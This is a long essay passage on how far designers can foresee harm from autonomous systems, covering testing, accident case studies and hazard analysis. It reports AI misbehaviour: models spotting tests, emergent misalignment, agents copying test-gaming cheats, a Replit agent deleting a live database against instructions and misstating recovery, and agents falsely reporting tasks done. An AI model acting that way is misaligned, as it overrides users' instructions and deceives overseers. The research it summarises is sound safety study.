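Rare disasters are harder to predict. If a million rehearsed conversations contain no catastrophic reply, the true rate could still be three in a million, which would mean about 3,000 catastrophic replies in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a rehearsal of one million.

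Agents are also harder than chatbots to test before release. An agent edits files and sends messages, and letting an unreleased agent do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, the simulation was so realistic that a third model, asked to pick out the real run, chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The sessions came from OpenAI's own employees, however, and people who use the agent for something new may put it in situations unlike any past session.

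### Machines that notice a test

Tests can predict how a system will behave in use only if it behaves the same way when it is not being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators could have learned almost nothing about the cars' emissions on the road from these tests, however many they ran. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

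Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary conversations. It identified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each set of standard tests as tests, and mistook about 5 per cent of ordinary conversations for tests. Often the format of a transcript revealed that it was a test, as when the task looked like an exam question.

A model that can recognise a test may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, the model explicitly considered that it was being tested in between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of cases, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018 per cent in ordinary use. The rate in the rehearsed conversations was much closer to that in ordinary use, which is one of the best arguments for that method.

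Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's suspicions that it was being tested seemed to affect its decisions more often in the tests for scheming and cheating than in the rehearsed conversations. Such suspicions may not change how well a model behaves, but if they make it behave better, the 3/n rule limits only the rate of failure under test, and the designer needs other evidence about the rate in use.

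### Bad code and bad character

The methods so far measure behaviour that somebody already had in mind. Designers are less able to predict behaviour of a kind they never thought to look for.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The resulting model wrote unsafe code, as a designer might have expected, but it also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions unrelated to code, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

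Betley and colleagues also trained models on two other sets of examples. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a computer security class. Neither set produced the effect, so the insecure code alone cannot explain it. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the original examples was deceiving the user.

Owain Evans, who led the research group, reported that before publication the group had asked other AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. Those researchers found the actual results highly surprising. This is better evidence that a harm was unforeseeable than is usually available, because people normally ask whether a harm was foreseeable only after they know what happened.

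Later work has made the effect less surprising. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts how other researchers produced it by training models from three other families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. A designer who trains a model on flawed examples today can therefore foresee that it may go wrong in unrelated areas, but not precisely where. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They also found signs that internal measurements of a model before the extra training can help predict how it will answer particular questions afterwards.

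Ordinary tests may not reveal a fault even after training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behaviour appeared well behaved in standard tests. But they gave bad answers when their standing instructions presented the task as a coding one, and did so more often as the share of insecure code grew. A designer would have needed to know the source of the fault to choose a test that revealed it.

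In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict such effects from the training examples alone. They trained 17 models on 32 sets of examples and checked for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. They then asked forecasters which kinds would increase for models and sets of examples the forecasters had not seen. On a balanced set of questions, where guessing would score 50 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8 per cent and Claude Fable 5 51 per cent. A purpose-built system, in which one model searched the examples for harmful patterns and a simple formula combined its findings with past results, scored 69.7 per cent.

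That is clearly better than chance, but the forecaster would still miss many problems. Chen and colleagues also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match what it does in conversation. They also had to list the 16 kinds of misbehaviour in advance. Such a forecaster would probably have helped Betley and colleagues only if somebody had thought to ask it whether training on bad code would make a model hostile to humans.

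### Cheating that spreads

A machine's surroundings can change its behaviour as much as its training does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents built on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, and software tests checked their code. One test was faulty, so no correct solution could pass it. Agents could honestly submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or dishonestly write code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

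When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. Vaid then put agents built on the same model in teams, under the same rule against cheating. Each team shared a record of its members' earlier code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

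Part of the cause was an innocent-looking sentence in the team agents' instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of these agents cheated. Vaid then added the sentence to the instructions for agents working alone, and 30 of 68 cheated. With the sentence removed from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

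Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw one went on to cheat. A warning from an honest teammate worked better when the system had not accepted the cheat. Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours and none of the code was labelled. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

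These results do not apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat himself, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem. So the experiments do not show how often cheating spreads through teams at work.

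An accurate estimate can still badly mislead a designer. Someone who tested the first model thoroughly on its own would expect about seven cheats from 100 agents. That is correct for agents working alone, but useless for predicting how a team that shares its results will behave. More tests of single agents would have made the designer more confident in the estimate without making it more accurate for the team.

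A designer could still have expected this kind of harm. People often copy colleagues who break a rule and get away with it, and language models learn from what people write. Now that Vaid has published the results, a company that sells teams of coding agents has little excuse for testing them only one at a time.

### Which machines designers can predict today

How much a designer can foresee depends mainly on how simple the machine is and how closely its past use resembles its future use:

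| System | Proof | Rate of harm | Kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat or a speed cap | Yes, for the control rule | Yes, from tests of the parts | Nearly all |
| Driverless cars in a city they know | Only for simple parts | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths | Most |
| A chatbot much like the previous one | Only for software around the model | Roughly, for common failures | Those that someone has looked for |
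| A team of AI agents in a new job | Only for limits placed around it | Not until it has been in use for a while | Many, but with serious gaps |

The designers of the agents in the last row most need a rate, because agents can act quickly and do great harm, but they are also the least able to get one. The team's tools, its tasks and the other agents it meets may all be new, so no earlier record closely matches its conditions. For now, these designers have to rely on the kinds of harm they can name and on firm limits for the worst of them. They can set these limits only for harms that they, or somebody they listened to, thought of in time.

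## Whether the harms in past accidents could have been foreseen

When a designer claims that nobody could have expected an accident, investigators and courts can sometimes check the claim against earlier emails, training courses and test results. In most of the well-documented cases, the designers could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, though not the exact failure. Foreseeing the kind of harm is roughly what negligence law requires. But people judge these cases knowing how they ended, and they look closely mainly at the ones that ended badly.

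### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25 to treat cancer with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired a very powerful electron beam at a metal target. If the target was out of place, the beam could hit the patient directly. The earlier Therac-20 had separate hardware to stop the beam if the machine's parts were in the wrong position. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for most of these checks, so a program controlled whether the beam could fire.

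In 1983 AECL analysed the ways its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could harm a patient, but left out programming errors. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, this was partly because much of the software came from the Therac-6 and Therac-20, where it had run for years without detectable errors. The analysts did include the event "computer selects wrong mode", but put its probability at four in a billion without justifying the figure.

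The clean record was misleading. A physicist later found that the Therac-20 had one of the Therac-25's software errors, but its hardware blew a fuse before the error could hurt anyone. The years without accidents were therefore evidence about the old software and hardware working together.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. After the first, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out, and AECL said it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch, replaced the mechanism and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. A modified machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a woman in December 1985, but nobody recognised the overdose until later accidents had been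 explained.

Two more overdoses followed in Tyler, Texas, three weeks apart. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the fault. If the operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the screen showed the correction but part of the machine stayed set for X-rays. The last overdose, again in Yakima, came from a different error. A counter in the program returned to zero at every 256th step, and whenever it did, the software skipped a safety check.

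AECL could have foreseen the risk of an overdose before it sold any Therac-25 machines, because its older machines had hardware to prevent one. The two software errors would have been much harder to find, but AECL did not need to find them to protect patients. In 1987 it added a circuit that cut off the beam after one dangerously strong pulse, whatever the cause. Leveson and Turner describe this as protection against a wide range of hardware and software faults.

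### The Boeing 737 MAX

Leveson and Turner point out that most software accidents do not involve coding errors. More often, as with the 737 MAX, the program does what its designers specified, but they left something out of the specification.

The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could counteract it with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds later.

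This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that Boeing had shared the result with the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves American aircraft. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and judged Boeing harshly, but this finding rests on the company's own documents.

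Boeing had other warnings. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing's version of MCAS for a military tanker used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far the airliner's version could move the stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. That June a test pilot found MCAS working against him, and an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot who fought MCAS might over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is close to what happened on both flights.

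Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and concluded that crews could handle it with familiar techniques. Some evidence supports that conclusion. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely.

However, Boeing had tested an easier situation than the one the crews faced. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the broken sensor. On the real flights, the broken sensor also made one pilot's control column shake and set off warnings that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and only one landed.

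Boeing could therefore have foreseen the kind of accident that happened to the Lion Air flight, including most of the mechanism. The Ethiopian crash was even more foreseeable, because by then Boeing and the FAA knew the fault, the sensor that triggered it and what it could do. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Of the accidents discussed here, the Ethiopian crash came closest to being foreseeable as a particular event, though nobody could have predicted which flight would crash.

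### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did all the driving on a mapped route. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was watching a video on her phone.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's record of what followed:

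| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No path, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

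Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

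At 1.2 seconds it recognised an emergency and then held back its brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for nothing. The delay sounds damning, but removing it alone would probably have changed little. The software also limited how fast braking could build up, to five metres per second squared in each second. In 1.2 seconds the car could have lost at most about:

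½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second

That is about 8 mph, so the car would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. The greater failure came earlier, when the software kept discarding her path. Uber later ran the scene through its improved software, which began braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her.

Uber had good reason to expect people to cross the road where the crash happened. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and Uber trained them for this. The company knew of the hazard and left the operator to deal with it. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but also held that Uber should have anticipated and managed the software's limits.

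Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking on, the car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the rest. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But a British research centre recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy and found that a standard car avoided the collision or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency so that both systems could run at the same time.

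In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This kind of harm was foreseeable, and a tester could have walked a bicycle across a closed road to see what the car did, even though nobody could have predicted that the software would classify her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon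 Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). This implies that the jury valued their total losses at about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

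Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a restriction to stop Autopilot from working on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that none of these was customary in 2019 and that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when it was made. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane might have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions, and claims that no car from 2019 would have prevented the crash.

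The objection about false alarms is reasonable, and McGee's foot on the accelerator makes it less certain that any of the safeguards would have worked. But Tesla could have foreseen that a driver might stop watching the road. In 2017, after a driver in Florida died while relying too heavily on Autopilot, the NTSB recommended two of the three safeguards to Tesla and other carmakers: restricting such systems to the roads they were designed for and monitoring drivers' attention better. General Motors already sold a system, Super Cruise, that worked only on mapped freeways and used a camera to track the driver's eyes. One competitor's system does not establish an industry custom, but it shows that these safeguards were possible.

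A jury can find that Tesla should have foreseen the danger without finding that its conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

### Waymo's cars on a closed freeway

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

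No one supervises these cars from the driver's seat, so Waymo had delegated all of the driving to them, including deciding which roads were open. Roadworks are routine on freeways, and police often close lanes at short notice, so a designer could have foreseen the general kind of failure in which a car does not recognise a closure. The attempt to pass the patrol cars is more unusual, but it is still a failure to obey people directing traffic.

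Waymo's excellent safety record elsewhere did little to help predict this incident, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Unlike in most of these cases, the authorities acted before anyone was hurt.

### Agents with access to real files

Software agents can do serious damage even when they control no physical machinery. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him incorrectly that he could not restore the data.

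Lemkin described all this in public posts as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Software engineers had kept the two apart for decades because people also delete things by mistake. Replit could hardly have predicted the command that deleted Lemkin's records, but it could have foreseen that an agent with access to a live database might damage it despite a plain English instruction not to.

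In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such failures. Their six agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, had email accounts, long-term memory and unrestricted use of their own virtual computers, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers used the agents over two weeks, and some tried to trick or overload them.

Across eleven case studies, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent was supposed to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

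The study is good evidence that these failures can happen, but a designer cannot use it to predict how often they will. The researchers set out to break the agents and chose which cases to describe. The software was also unreliable, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. Some attacks failed, such as one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email.

Even so, Shapira and colleagues found these problems in two weeks on isolated machines. Before such a study, designers might have disagreed about whether an agent would disable something useful to keep a secret. Anyone who now sells agents with the same access can expect similar failures.

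### Judging with the outcome known

Each of these harms seems easy to foresee now, partly because we know it happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured this effect. They asked people about a city that had to decide whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case it became blocked and caused a flood. One group had only the information available to the city beforehand. A second group also learned that a flood had occurred, and had to decide whether the city had been negligent. Under the instructions, the precaution was necessary if the chance of a flood was greater than ten per cent.

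Only 24 per cent of participants who did not know about the flood judged the precaution necessary, but 57 per cent of those who knew about it judged the city negligent for not taking it. A third group was warned about hindsight and told to set it aside, but 56 per cent of them still found the city negligent.

Trained judges may resist hindsight bias better in some matters. Rachlinski and two colleagues later found that judges ruled on the legality of police searches in much the same way whether or not they knew what the searches had uncovered. But a jury decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, so the business groups are right to worry about hindsight bias in that case.

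Evidence from before the accident is a partial remedy. Boeing's pilot used the word "catastrophic" six years before anyone died, so hindsight cannot have influenced him. What a designer did can be even better evidence than what anyone wrote. People do not fit hardware against a danger they have never imagined, or train staff for one. The table separates what was known before each harm from what only the harm or its investigation revealed:

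| Case | Known beforehand | Known only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Older machines needed hardware to prevent overdoses | The two software errors |
| 737 MAX | A slow response could be catastrophic, and MCAS used one sensor | How real crews would react to the fault and its alerts together |
| Tempe | People crossed between junctions on the route | How the software would misread this woman |
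| Tesla | Drivers using Autopilot stopped watching the road | That McGee would drop his phone there |
| Replit | Live databases need separating from test ones | The command that deleted Lemkin's data |

A document written before an accident can make the harm seem more foreseeable than it was if someone picked the document out because of the accident. The House committee collected about 600,000 pages on the 737 MAX, and the engineer's question about the sensor takes up one line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers raise 1,000 such questions about a new aircraft and only one concerns a fault that will cause a crash. That question looks like a clear warning after the crash, but beforehand each question had a one in 1,000 chance of being the important one.

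This does not excuse a company that ignores all of these questions. If each question cost $100,000 to settle, a thousand of them would cost $100 million, far less than the harm from one crash of a full airliner. Boeing had also copied its simulator result into its own requirements for MCAS several times, so it did not have to find the result among a thousand emails.

### A sample chosen by disaster

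Hindsight affects how people judge an accident, and studying only cases that ended in accidents can also mislead them. Investigators rarely study an aircraft at length if it has never crashed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 companies dismiss an engineer's warning and five of them later have an accident. Anyone who studied only those five would find a dismissed warning every time, and might conclude that dismissing a warning is nearly always followed by an accident, when this happened in five per cent of cases. They would also not know how many of the other 95 companies were right to dismiss the warning.

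The better-documented accidents are probably the more foreseeable ones. Courts and legislatures can force a company to hand over its emails, and they are more likely to do so when they already suspect that somebody ignored a danger. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so only partial information survives about how AECL developed the software. Other harms may have no record at all because nobody has connected them to a machine. For example, if dust from a delivery robot's wheels were slowly poisoning people, there might be no accident report.

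We cannot use the famous accidents to estimate what share of the harm from autonomous systems is foreseeable. For that, researchers would have to choose a set of systems before anyone knew how they would turn out, record the harms that designers and outsiders expected, and then wait to see what happened. The survey that Betley and colleagues ran before publishing their work on insecure code was a small step in this direction, and it suggests that a machine can misbehave in ways that even specialists do not expect. The famous accidents include no clear example of harm from such misbehavior, but harm of this kind would be less likely to become a famous accident.

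In each of the earlier accidents, the designer knew of the general danger, or had been warned about it, before the machine hurt anyone. The accidents therefore refute the stronger claim that nobody could have anticipated the harm unpredictable machines do. The designers' usual mistake was to rely on one safeguard without checking that it would work. AECL relied on its software, while Boeing, Uber and Tesla relied on a person reacting in time. A pilot in Boeing's own simulator had already failed to react in time.

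## How hard a designer must look for hazards

AECL analysed the Therac-25's hazards before selling the machine, and Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator. Both companies could say they had looked for hazards, so a duty to anticipate achieves little without some standard for the search. Engineers have developed fairly detailed methods for finding hazards. Legislators increasingly require designers to search for them, but mostly do not specify how thorough the search must be.

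### Analysing the delivery robots

Older methods of hazard analysis focus mostly on parts that might break. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each component could fail and what would happen if it did. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Both methods are less useful when every part works as intended and the result is still dangerous.

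Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly for such cases. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps, which the robot company could follow.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries and damaged property. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A hazard must be something the designers can influence, such as "a robot comes too close to a person" or "a robot blocks a road", but not heavy rain. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "a robot must not block a road". Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because "the robot moves unsafely" doesn't specify what to prevent.

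Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. A supermarket dispatcher sends the robot on a route and can order it to halt. The robot's software controls the motor and brakes, using information from cameras and wheel sensors. The diagram may already show a gap, such as a dispatcher who can halt a robot but can't see whether it is on a tram line.

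In the third step, the analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the command to brake, they might write:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give the command | The robot drives into a child |
| The software gives the command | The robot stops in the middle of a road |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot brakes only after rolling off the kerb |
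| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot releases its brakes while still on a steep ramp |

These four categories are, as Leveson and Thomas say, "provably complete", but analysts still have to think of the child, the road and the ramp themselves.

Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe action. The software may have wrong information about its surroundings, or its rules may not suit the situation. They also look for cases in which the software gives the right command but the brakes do not respond.

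Suppose the company programs its robots to stop whenever a pedestrian comes within a metre. At a busy crossing, a robot sets off on a green light with 20 people around it. Somebody is always within a metre, so it stops in the road. The crowd walks on, the lights change, and a driver swerves around the robot and hits a cyclist. The cameras, software and brakes all work as the engineers specified. An engineer looking for worn brakes and broken cameras could easily miss this hazard, but the second row of the table leads directly to it.

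The company could make the robots wait at the kerb until the crossing is clear enough. The analysts would then have to go through the four types again, because a robot that waits there too long may block a wheelchair user.

Leveson and Thomas describe a real case in Washington state, where a rental company had fitted its cars with anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the devices disabled them all, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

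STPA suits learning machines because analysts do not have to predict what a trained network will do. They assume it may give any command at the worst moment, and look for ways to prevent the harm. They also cannot dismiss an unsafe action just because a safeguard exists. Uber and Tesla would have benefited from that rule, since both relied on an attentive driver as a safeguard.

The method lists hazards but does not estimate how often each will occur. It also focuses on commands and feedback, so it would probably not have helped anyone identify the poisonous dust from the robots' wheels.

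Researchers have begun to apply STPA to advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities. If they fall behind, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A developer can satisfy this constraint only with a reliable way to measure what the model can do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that every AI in a system may operate as its designers trained it to and still create a hazard, much like the robot at the crossing.

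### Situations that nobody has listed

The international standard ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, deals with cars that are dangerous although nothing in them has broken. The designers may have left something out of the specification, or the sensors and software may not be good enough for the road. The standard covers foreseeable misuse by drivers but not deliberate abuse. It was written for road vehicles, but its division of situations into four areas also works for pavement robots:

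| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Crossing an empty side street | Stopping in a crowd at a crossing |
| Unknown | A carnival parade, which the robot would handle well although nobody has tried it | A glass wall, which the robot would take for open pavement although nobody has noticed |

Designers deal with known unsafe situations by changing the machine or restricting where it goes, then testing it again. To find unknown ones, they drive the vehicle in many places and simulate unusual combinations of weather, traffic and people. When a test reveals a problem with glass walls, for example, it becomes a known hazard that engineers can fix. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, designers are supposed to prove that the vehicle behaves safely in known situations and to make the chance of it meeting an unknown unsafe one low enough.

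Testers cannot count the situations they have never seen, but they can estimate how often the robots will meet them. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next trip brings a new kind of situation ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of trips

Suppose testers record every awkward situation in 10,000 trips, and 40 kinds occur only once. The chance that a new trip will involve a kind they haven't recorded is then about 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4 per cent. In a fleet that makes 50,000 trips a day, that is about 200 trips a day. After 100,000 test trips, there might be 100 kinds that had occurred only once, which would reduce the figure to about 50 trips a day. Ten times as much testing would have cut the number of such trips by only three quarters.

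Most of these situations may be harmless, and the estimate holds only if the test streets resemble the streets where the robots will work. Still, the estimate is a better basis for deciding whether to keep testing than the company's feeling that it has tested a lot.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

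The robot company might claim that its robots are safe enough to deliver groceries by daylight on the pavements of one town. It would break this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The robots cannot hit anyone hard enough to cause a serious injury, as the speed cap and crash tests with dummies show.
- They rarely hit anyone at all, as the record of test trips shows.
- They do not block roads, as trials at the town's busiest crossings show.
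- If any of this changes, the company will find out from its monitoring and can halt the fleet.

This layout helps a critic find the weak points. For example, the speed cap does not stop a robot from rolling faster down a steep ramp, so the first claim fails unless the company keeps the robots off such ramps or fits better brakes. The argument also covers only daylight, so the company would need new evidence before using the robots at night.

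A safety case cannot address a hazard that nobody found. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic search, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk. The people who write the case usually want to release the product, so someone with no stake in the release should review the case.

### Precautions that need less foresight

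Restricting what a machine can do also reduces the harm from hazards that nobody has found, and ISO 21448 includes this among its safety measures. A robot that uses only streets the company has surveyed will meet fewer surprises. But it must recognise when it has left those streets, and Waymo's cars drove into a closed stretch of freeway.

Making actions slower or reversible also helps. If a software agent's deletions only moved files to a bin for 30 days, people could recover from mistakes that no engineer had imagined. They could also stop a mistaken payment if the bank held it for an hour and somebody checked it in that time.

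In a staged release, the designer gives a new version to a few users first. Suppose an update to the robots has a fault that causes one collision in every 5,000 trips. Across the whole fleet, that would mean ten collisions a day. If the company first updates one robot in 50, those robots make 1,000 trips a day, and over two weeks it should expect:

14,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2.8 collisions

The chance of seeing no collisions during the trial is about six per cent, so the company would probably catch the fault after a few collisions. A smaller fault would be harder to catch, because if it only doubled the normal rate, to one collision in 50,000 trips, there would be about a three in four chance of seeing none during the trial.

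Monitoring is more sensitive if the company also counts events more common than injuries, such as emergency stops. If these happen a hundred times as often as collisions, a doubling in their rate would show up within the two weeks. Engineers can then investigate before anyone gets hurt.

All this depends on the designer being able to withdraw the system. The robot company can halt its fleet within minutes. A company that has published a language model's weights cannot recall the copies others have downloaded, so it should search harder for hazards before release than a company that keeps the model on its own servers.

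### Do the newer methods find more hazards?

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at a much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so they may be biased in its favor.

Independent results are more mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied STPA, FMEA and FTA to the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. They identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA, but it took longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both.

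*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This suggests that a modest search can be worth the effort, although it is easier to see which defects mattered after the incidents.

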